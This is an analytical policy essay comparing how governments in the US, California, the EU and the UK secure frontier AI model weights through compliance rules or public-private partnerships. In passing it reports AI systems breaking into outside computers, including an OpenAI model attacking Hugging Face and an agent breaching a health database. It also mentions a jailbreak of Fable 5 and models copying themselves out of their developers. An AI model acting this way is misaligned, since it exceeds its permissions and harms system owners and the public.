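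Both sides had a reasonable position on the contract. An army doesn't want to discover mid-operation that its software won't do something lawful, and a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could have ended the argument by buying from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

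The penalty went much further than a lost contract. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic had an obvious interest in estimating high, but a smaller developer facing the same threat might well have given in, and could have struggled to pay for two lawsuits.

This dispute was about how the military could use a model, and the government's leverage came mainly from being a customer. A security partnership would give officials more ways to apply pressure, such as delaying clearances, withholding threat warnings or closing a shared site. If the majority's reading of the 2018 law stands, a developer that frankly tells an agency how it can change its model may be providing evidence for excluding it.

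Anthropic still cooperated with the government on security after the designation. It briefed several agencies on Mythos and later told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses. The damage is more likely to appear in which agreements companies are willing to sign. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, although they were supporting Anthropic and had reason to emphasise the danger.

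### Soft nationalization

Some writers on AI policy use the term "soft nationalization" for the state gradually gaining control over AI developers through measures such as oversight, vetting of staff, limits on customers and a say over computing power. Shareholders still own the companies, but they and the managers make fewer and fewer of the decisions. These writers consider outright nationalization unlikely, partly because the companies are so large and the legal and political resistance would be fierce. Their critics reply that a government frightened enough of superintelligent AI would overcome those obstacles.

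Many of these measures have a good security purpose, and several are ordinary parts of a partnership, but the danger comes from combining them. Leicht thinks the process has already begun without much law behind it. Developers do what officials ask, partly because they fear something worse. He writes that when the administration felt excluded from decisions about Fable 5, it put sweeping export controls on the model and took it off the market. He concludes that no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking first.

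Governments can also use early access to models to pressure companies. An agency that sees a model several weeks before its release can delay the release by testing slowly, without issuing an order that the company could challenge in court. Government testing is still worth having, but a deadline and a written reason for any delay would make such pressure harder to hide.

Leicht thinks the state should be involved because the security risks are real, but he worries that its control over AI could become permanent. A government that controls advanced chips and the best models could use them to watch other developers and decide who else may build such systems.

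SL5 facilities could make abuse harder to detect. To keep out spies, they are meant to let very few people near the hardware, so very few would know if an official or an executive used a model against political opponents. A secure site therefore needs tamper-proof records of who uses its models and for what, and someone outside the chain of command who is allowed to read them.

### How much would the safeguards help?

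Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, written decision rights and multi-year funding. Leicht wants to divide oversight among intelligence and civilian agencies, Congress and third parties. All four ideas are useful, but each leaves serious risks in place.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces most | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Captured officials and wasted public money | Officials who ignore the findings |
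| Written decision rights | Confusion over who decides and who is to blame | Punishment under some other law |
| Multi-year funding | Yearly budget fights | Cancellation, and a company that needs the state more |
| Divided oversight | Secrecy and concentration of power | An executive that acts before the others can |

An audit protects a company from the state only if officials have to consider the results before they act. In the Anthropic dispute, outside companies and the Pentagon itself were already testing each new version of Claude, but the documents supporting the designation did not discuss whether those tests could detect the dangers Michael described. Auditors can also become dependent on whoever pays them or gives them access, which again creates a risk of capture.

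Rights written into an agreement have a similar weakness. Anthropic's two restrictions were already in the terms that governed the military's use of Claude, and the Pentagon used a different legal power to punish the company for insisting on them. A clause in a security agreement would not bind an official acting under the 2018 law. Congress could partly fix this by narrowing that law to deliberate sabotage, or by forbidding agencies to penalise a company for what it reveals in a security partnership.

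Longer-term funding protects a five-year building project from a bad budget year, but not from an administration that wants to end it. It also makes the developer more dependent on the government. A company that receives a tenth of its income from the state can refuse a demand more easily than one that receives half. A government could limit this dependence by paying for particular buildings and research projects and leaving the developer to earn its income elsewhere.

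Divided oversight is probably the best protection against concentrated power, because officials would have to win over several bodies to abuse their power. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that views on Anthropic differ even within the current administration. Leicht would keep civilian agencies involved, have Congress pass a law soon, and build up outside evaluators until they are better at testing models than the NSA. He admits that none of this would stop a government determined to get its way. Congress is also slow, and when it legislates in a hurry after a disaster, as it did with the Patriot Act in 2001, it often gives the executive more power.

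Courts were the quickest check in Anthropic's case. Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations 17 days after the company sued. But the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation during a military conflict, and deferred to the Pentagon on national security again in September. Judges are likely to be just as cautious about a partnership whose main purpose is to protect national security. A developer that enters one must accept some risk that the government will use the relationship against it, at least until Congress or the courts set clearer limits.

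## Which model do governments use for AI now?

The European Union comes closest to compliance delegation. Its law requires developers to secure their most capable models, but leaves them to choose most of the defences and pay for them. The United States and the United Kingdom mainly rely on voluntary cooperation, although in summer 2026 the US government also forced one developer to withdraw its best models and got another to restrict a release. California has its own law, which differs enough from federal policy to be treated separately.

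| | US federal government | California | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | Each developer, though officials may intervene over a particular model | Each developer, in a public plan it must then follow | The law, in general terms; the developer fills in which attackers it will stop | Each developer, with government guidance |
| Who knows the threat? | Developers and intelligence agencies, which are supposed to share with willing companies | The developer | The developer | Developers and intelligence agencies |
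| Who pays? | Developers for defences, taxpayers for intelligence and model testing | Developers | Developers | Developers for defences, taxpayers for intelligence and model testing |
| Who answers for failure? | The developer, to customers and investors; officials can also restrict exports or cancel contracts | The developer, to the state's attorney general | The developer, to the European Commission | The developer, to customers and investors |

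None of these governments explicitly requires developers to keep out foreign intelligence services. Much of their recent activity concerns attacks made with AI rather than the theft of AI systems, in large part because of one AI model.

### Mythos and Glasswing: a company acts first

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release it widely. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It also committed $100 million to help them. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

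No law required any of this. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay published in Just Security that month, argued that the public should feel relieved but not protected, because another company might have sold the model to everyone or published its weights. It called for regulators who can test a model before release and pause the release if the risk is unacceptable.

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Tews (2026) drew the opposite lesson in *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*. Glasswing's partners first asked for strict confidentiality because they feared their findings would help attackers. By May, Anthropic had decided that secrecy was the bigger danger, and it let partners share flaws, tools and fixes with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public. Tews thinks a federal agency would still have been drafting its comments at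 that point, and so argues that industry should lead. Government should then follow quickly, in Tews's view, by turning good practice into standards and setting minimum requirements to prevent the worst outcomes.

The two writers disagree less than they seem to, since both want some minimum rules. Tews has a good argument about software flaws, because a fix that arrives a month late may be useless. Speed matters less for guarding model weights, where the hardest work takes years and companies have little incentive to start. But the power to pause a release doesn't protect weights either, because Mythos was worth stealing from the day Anthropic finished training it, whether or not anyone was allowed to buy it.

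Just Security also mentions reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but a company that had been unusually careful about whom it admitted apparently still failed to keep others out. The company's goodwill was not enough to prevent this, and a rule requiring it to block unauthorised users might not have prevented it either.

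The essay was wrong to say that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. Two months later, the US government stopped Anthropic from offering the model's successors.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The oldest part of the American system is a set of voluntary agreements to test models. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI's forerunner access to their major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

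This testing is a full partnership because companies contribute the models and the government contributes specialists, some with access to classified knowledge about weapons. The tests examine what a model can do, which helps show how well it should be guarded, but a developer could pass all of them while keeping the model's weights on a badly protected server. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the first agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results.

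CAISI has little money for such a job. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* puts its operating budget at $15 million, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI needs $84 million a year for its work under President Trump's AI plan. In June, a House committee approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

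The centre has since lost some of its independence. By October, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

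Closer ties to the White House might help the centre get things done, since its work overlaps with that of several larger agencies. But they also make it harder for a developer to know whether scientists or politicians are seeing its unreleased model.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities:

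1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of those abilities and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site.
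4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order also created a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but none of its tasks covers how developers should guard their model weights.

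Government access to AI models adds a security risk, because every additional place that holds details of a model is another place to steal them from. The order sensibly makes access subject to protections for confidentiality and cybersecurity and against insider risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding this information could attract attackers. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that a voluntary process will have gaps if major developers don't take part.

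The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from using that section to impose such a requirement, but it doesn't take away powers they have under other laws, such as export controls.

The framework for carrying out the order met its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Officials told them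 that the tests would not cover models with openly available weights for now. This exemption makes more sense for theft than for the cyberattacks the order is about, because anyone may already download an open model, but it can still be good at hacking.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published benchmark would tell attackers which abilities the government worries about, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money, should assess the models. The agencies would still make the final decision. It also recommends that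 NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be easier because the criteria needn't reveal anything about the benchmark.

### An order to form partnerships

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a document much closer to the partnership Gekker and colleagues recommend. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that help secure the most advanced American AI.

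According to the memorandum, these partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint red teaming, help with vetting staff, better physical and cyber security for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. They may also include joint research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", which is one of the four premises of the case for partnership. A separate provision gave officials 90 days to plan access to computing for national security work, including new high-security AI facilities, if Congress provides the money.

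The memorandum lists nearly all the joint work that researchers have proposed. But the agencies "may" do this work, rather than must, and only with willing companies. The memorandum includes no budget or target Security Level, and it doesn't require the partners to publish what they agree. A developer can ask for help, but it can also decline it, even if it neglects its security. In the earlier illustration, help without an obligation made a company safer but also led it to cut its own budget.

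Under the same memorandum, other disputes can affect a security partnership. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including one that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence. A developer that quarrelled with the Pentagon over contract terms, as Anthropic did, might therefore need an exception to keep a contract-based security partnership.

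### The talks before the summer releases

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use, a week after the executive order. Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. In mid-June, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive that made Anthropic take offline both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related but more restricted model.

The government and the industry had no shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls. The Biden administration had required developers to share safety test results, including results on jailbreaking, but Trump had scrapped that requirement.

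At the end of June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the users one by one, 高 reports. OpenAI released the models widely after further negotiations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Both statements deserve some caution, because OpenAI will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model and the White House had promised not to license models.

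Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, described the arrangement to Yicai as a kind of soft compliance system, because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk. Five Democratic senators complained that the White House was giving developers changing instructions instead of clear rules.

This compliance regime lacked most of what makes one work. Developers had no published requirement to meet, no date by which they could expect a decision, and no single agency to deal with. The government showed that it can act within days when it is worried, but its worry was what customers might do with the models. Officials do not appear to have delayed any release because the developer's weights were too easy to steal.

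### A pledge and a task force

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after their chief executives met Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and stop the models from hacking other systems, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review reports on the controls. Several AI systems had broken into outside computers that year, including an OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face.

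Trump called the pledge "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. The audits could still be useful if they also cover protection against theft, since auditors already inside a company can check its security as well as its models. But defence contractors did a poor job of reporting on their own security even when they had binding duties, so a moral duty alone probably won't work better.

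On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). By mid-October the force had started work with a 120-day deadline, ending around February 2027, and had told AI developers to report incidents. It warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

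Clayton oversees the agencies that know the most about foreign spies, so the force could be a good way to warn developers. An intelligence chief is a less obvious choice to explain AI policy to the public, especially after a summer when the main policy document was secret.

### California: keep your own promises

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

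The state therefore makes a developer's own policy binding, rather than deciding how secure the developer must be. This improves on pure self-regulation because it is harder for the developer to quietly abandon a security measure, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less. The fine is also small compared with the $640 million that the company in the earlier illustration saved by underspending on security.

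The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft under this rule.

New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Just Security points out that neither state lets its regulators halt a release or demand particular safeguards.

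### The European Union: a duty to be "adequate"

The EU's AI Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 55, it must also ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty also applies to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU, including the leading American developers.

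"Adequate" is the vaguest kind of outcome-based standard. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that makes it more precise, and the European Commission endorsed the code in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

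A developer that follows the code first writes down a security goal, which lists the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must take into account what the model can do now and is likely to do later, and it must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The first two groups correspond roughly to SL3. The code does not name states, so they count only if the developer expects them, and a developer that underestimates foreign spies can set too low a goal.

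The code then requires the developer to keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, restrict who can reach them, check the backgrounds of people with access, and have outsiders review its security. The developer may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose. The duties also cover the risk of a model copying itself out of the company, which the code treats as a kind of insider threat. A developer doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from it. The developer must send the authorities a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Unlike the Californian rule, this duty applies even if nobody is hurt.

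Just Security criticised the EU's rules for letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The criticism is fair for the dangers of using a model, and partly fair for security, because developers set their own security goals. But the rules' list of security defences is more concrete than anything in American law, and a regulator can check most of it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can:

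- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model, using outside experts and access to source code if necessary
- require a developer to reduce a serious risk
- restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The maximum fine is always at least €15 million, which avoids a weakness of the SAFE-AI sketch, where a cap based on revenue made fines trivial for a start-up. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

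The Commission's lack of knowledge is likely to be a bigger problem than any lack of powers. It has no spy agency, because intelligence remains the business of the member states, and the AI Act does not oblige those states to warn developers or lend them red teams. Most of the weights are in American data centres, where European officials would find it hard to test the defences. The Commission can notice a missing background check, but it would struggle to tell a developer that its security goal is wrong because a particular intelligence service is already interested in its staff.

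### The United Kingdom: expertise without a law

Britain is the opposite case, with good knowledge of models but little power to compel developers. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023, after its forerunner received £100 million. It tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but has no legal right to see a model. Like CAISI, the institute mainly studies what models can do and how easily users can get past their safeguards.

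The National Cyber Security Centre is better placed to help prevent theft. It can draw on GCHQ's intelligence about foreign hackers and its own experience with Huawei. In 2023, it published guidelines for secure AI development with its American counterpart, CISA. The government published a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security in 2025. Both documents cover ordinary AI systems as well as frontier models, and neither specifies a level of protection against attacks by states.

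British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that countries should agree on principles for AI before Britain passes a law, although in September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. In a speech on 30 November that year, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

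This order makes some sense for Britain, because a British law would have limited reach over companies that build and store most of their models in the United States. But the compact looks like a weak way to protect models from theft, because the G20 includes China and Russia. They might agree that humans should control AI, but they are unlikely to help American companies keep secrets from them.

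A smaller group of allies can go further on security. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promised to work on compatible security standards, share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. With compatible standards, developers would not have to prove the same thing twice. The agreement binds only the governments, so it can improve their knowledge of AI risks but does not change developers' obligations.

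Singapore is in a weaker position because it has no leading frontier developer. In October, its national security minister, K. Shanmugam, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and asked them to tell governments immediately when something goes wrong and to give early warning of threats. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health database earlier in the year. According to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026), Shanmugam said, "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies."

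## Which model gives more security, and can they be combined?

Mitch and colleagues rate mandatory standards highest for the security they would achieve, and voluntary collaboration between government and industry lowest. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to disagree. They scored public-private partnerships at 38.50 for importance, slightly ahead of security auditing (36.83), which is a basic tool of any compliance regime. But they scored auditing much higher than partnerships on cost-effectiveness (1.74 versus 0.17).

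These numbers conflict largely because each group of researchers counted different things as a partnership. Taken at face value, the numbers would make partnership at once the weakest option, a very important one and a poor use of effort.

### What the ratings measure

Mitch and colleagues compared their three compliance regimes and the voluntary alternative as follows:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
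|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards (SAFE-AI) | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification (FASSO) | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Low | Low | High |

The table's ratings are the researchers' judgements about designs that nobody has tried. Each row gives security and compliance the same rating, largely because both depend on how many developers a scheme covers and how firmly it binds them, so the table contains less independent information than it appears to.

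*Partnership or Compliance* doesn't recommend its top-rated option to everyone. It suggests that a mandate may be necessary if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is more moderate. It also concedes that an industry scheme could perform better than its rating if developers used their expertise to find cheap, effective defences.

Gekker and colleagues used a more formal method. Fourteen people attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, and rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. The researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect the wording of the scoring guide. Seven other experts then estimated how much effort each project would take, including the difficulty of coordinating people as well as the money. Finally, two researchers counted the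 substantial efforts already under way. The formula was:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+1" represents the new project. If nine groups are already working on a problem, the formula credits a newcomer with a tenth of the value.

Partnerships and auditing have nearly the same importance score, so almost all of the tenfold difference in cost-effectiveness comes from the denominator, which works out to about 226 for partnerships and 21 for auditing. The denominator is larger for partnerships because the experts expected them to take far more effort, the researchers found more groups already working on them, or both, and neither reason would make a working partnership less secure.

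An online hub of security resources ranked highest for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, although it scored only 8.75 for importance. Confidential computing scored 42.73 for importance and 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. Cost-effectiveness is a useful measure for a small charity looking for a manageable project, but it should matter less to a government, which can take on difficult projects that others can't.

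The difference in rated importance between partnerships and auditing is too small to be meaningful. A 5 counts for so much more than a 4 that a single expert changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised an item's average by at least 6.4 points, almost four times that difference. The published averages and spreads imply that a third of the raters gave partnerships the top score, and a third gave it to auditing.

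The panel was also small, and the organisers recruited it mainly through professional networks. Only five of the 30 people they invited took part in the early interviews that shaped the list of projects. The count of existing efforts missed confidential work, which is presumably common in this field. Irregular, where three of the authors work, also sells auditing.

### Why the findings conflict less than they seem to

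Mitch and colleagues rate collaboration "low", but that rating applies only where there are no binding rules, so it mostly reflects their absence. SAFE-AI, which they rate "high", already includes some state help through government red teams.

Gekker and colleagues count mandates and direct funding as forms of partnership too, but the panel's score of 38.50 applies only to "Public-private partnerships for large investments in secure AI solutions". The experts separately scored sharing intelligence with AI developers at 46.75, the second-highest score of all, and government help with background checks at 24.20.

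The auditing score is ambiguous too. The experts rated the development of auditing protocols, not a law requiring companies to undergo audits. The paper's first suggested project under this heading is government red-teaming, which is shared work by almost any definition.

It is clearer to ask separately whether the developer has binding duties and whether the state helps it meet them.

| | Little state help | State contributes intelligence, skills or money |
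|---|---|---|
| No binding duties | Self-regulation | The collaboration that Mitch and colleagues rate "low" |
| Binding duties | Compliance delegation, as in the European Union | SAFE-AI, and the partnerships with mandates that Gekker and colleagues include |

Both papers are consistent with the view that combining binding rules with state help (the bottom right) gives the most security, but neither tested this by comparing binding rules with and without that help. In the earlier illustration of security spending, a company that spent the best amount for society had a 4% risk of a breach without help and a 2% risk with it, but that result depended on an invented figure for how useful the help would be.

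### Rules up to SL4, state help for SL5

The simplest way to combine the models is to divide the work by Security Level. A law would require SL3 and SL4, and public money would fund only SL5. If the law took effect at the start of 2027, the experts' time estimates suggest deadlines of early 2028 for SL3 and early 2030 for SL4. SL5 would follow in 2032 at the earliest.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments could also make permission to deploy a model depend on its developer's Security Level. For example, a developer might need to reach SL4 before it could sell a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. But the model needs protection as soon as it exists, so the rule would work better if it also applied before training.

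The division should apply to funding but not to sharing information. A developer still working towards SL3 can use a warning about a foreign intelligence service, and the government has no reason to withhold it until the company reaches SL4. Funding needs a stricter boundary because a developer could relabel ordinary security work as SL5 and charge taxpayers for it. An independent auditor should therefore confirm that the developer has reached SL4 before the state pays for anything beyond it.

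The hardest problem is what to do if a model needs SL5 before anyone can provide it. The government could accept the risk, make the developer keep the weights in fewer places with fewer staff, or stop the training. All three options are unattractive, but it would help to settle in advance who decides and on what grounds. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes legislation that would let governments escalate gradually, from demanding more information, testing and safeguards to restricting access to computing power or imposing stronger public control. Microsoft designed this for models with dangerous abilities, but it would also suit models that would be too dangerous if stolen. Developers would at least know the possible steps beforehand, unlike when the US government restricted models in summer 2026.

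### Industry writes, government enforces

Co-regulation, as used for the American electricity grid, would make better use of developers' technical knowledge. Mitch and colleagues note that even the industry-led regimes they studied depended on powers authorised by government, which an AI consortium would not have unless a legislature granted them.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, proposed such a grant in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 14 September 2026. Congress would authorise a self-regulatory organisation that could fund and certify evaluators, set rules for AI developers, respond to incidents and enforce standards. The Commerce Department could be responsible for it, working with the Treasury, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. American stockbrokers already have such a body, FINRA,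 which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises.

The intelligence agencies' role is the most useful part of this plan for preventing theft, because the agencies know more about foreign spies than developers do. Nguyen also thinks a proper legal basis would make independent evaluators more credible than the White House's secretive voluntary process does.

FINRA is an imperfect model for AI. It oversees thousands of firms, so no single firm can easily control its rules, but there are perhaps ten frontier AI developers. Each would know exactly how a proposed standard would affect its rivals, and three or four could block a strict standard. The public authority would therefore need the power to reject a weak draft, and probably to write its own standard if the industry missed a deadline.

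### Legal protection in return for better security

A safe harbour rewards companies for good security instead of punishing them for bad security. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, builds a whole system of oversight around this idea:

1. The government authorises several private bodies to oversee AI developers.
2. A developer can choose to join one of them.
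3. The body checks that the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law would otherwise expect.
4. In return, the developer gets protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse its models.

The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks one central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that governments should try several approaches because nobody knows which will work. Developers could pick the most lenient body, but the proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government would continue to oversee the bodies.

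Parts of Ball's proposal would suit AI security well. Ball wants to oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update models constantly and new training methods make legal thresholds outdated. Some thresholds based on training missed the first "reasoning" models, although these were clearly at the frontier. Overseeing companies also makes more sense for preventing theft, since a spy reaches the weights through a company's staff, offices and networks. An outside body could also pass technical lessons between rival companies, which might risk breaking competition law by sharing them directly.

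The reward is less suitable. It protects developers only from claims about what customers do, so it does not cover misuse by thieves. A foreign intelligence service that runs a stolen model is also unlikely to cause a lawsuit, because the victims may never learn which model it used. Developers therefore have little reason to seek protection from claims about theft.

A government could address this by making protection from misuse claims conditional on good security, such as SL4. But a company would join only if the protection were worth more to it than the cost of the extra security. In the earlier illustration, better security left the company $640 million worse off, so it would have to expect the legal protection to save it at least that much. A developer that expected few lawsuits would stay out, and that developer might have the weakest defences.

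A safe harbour might also stop people from suing an AI developer when a customer uses its model to harm them, even if better safeguards could have prevented the harm. It therefore looks more useful as a reward for exceeding a mandatory minimum than as a replacement for one.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside inspectors see a company for a few days, often after it has had time to prepare. Two developers have agreed to let assessors stay longer. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

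Anthropic compared METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The two groups do similar daily work but have very different powers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | METR | The four outside organisations | A public regulator |
| Basis for access | Anthropic's decision | Agreements, each with its own scope | Law |
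| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | The assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Findings are mostly confidential |
| If the company ignores a finding | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | The regulator can order changes and impose penalties |

METR and OpenAI's assessors can tell the public more than bank examiners usually can, which is an advantage where no regulator is ready to act. But both developers invited their assessors and could presumably end the arrangements.

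Legal powers don't guarantee security either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An assessor can tell a regulator about a problem, but the regulator still has to be willing to use its powers.

The new arrangements are a promising but incomplete way to protect model weights. An assessor on site every week might notice engineers copying weights without a second person's approval, which an annual audit could easily miss. However, the organisations involved are known mainly for studying how AI models behave, rather than for counter-espionage. Employee-like access also makes the assessors worth recruiting for foreign intelligence services, so they need the same vetting as the staff they work beside. A government could lend them security-cleared specialists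 who know how those services operate.

Another weakness is that evaluators can have financial ties to the companies they assess. Nguyen points out that AI companies have often paid evaluators for testing and hired away their staff with better pay. He wants the companies to finance a separate non-profit that would fund the evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on pleasing a particular developer. Gekker and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, separating audits from paid advice and letting the government make spot checks. For much the same reason, American law has since 2002 restricted the consulting services that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit.

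A stronger version would write the assessors' role into law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on the oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants, with consequences for companies that hide known risks. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the security agencies would first publish a common scale of hazards and the safeguards required at each level. Every examiner would then apply the same standard, instead of whatever each developer had promised.

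The nuclear regulator has at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor site. Two inspectors at each of ten frontier developers would be only 20 people, although each developer has several sites and the inspectors would need support from specialists. Their wages would be tiny compared with the cost of SL5, but finding 20 people who understand both AI systems and espionage would be harder than paying them.

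### Who should run which defence?

Combining the two models requires deciding who does each job, and the best candidate is usually whoever already has the necessary knowledge and legal powers.

| Defence | Who should run it | Why |
|---|---|---|
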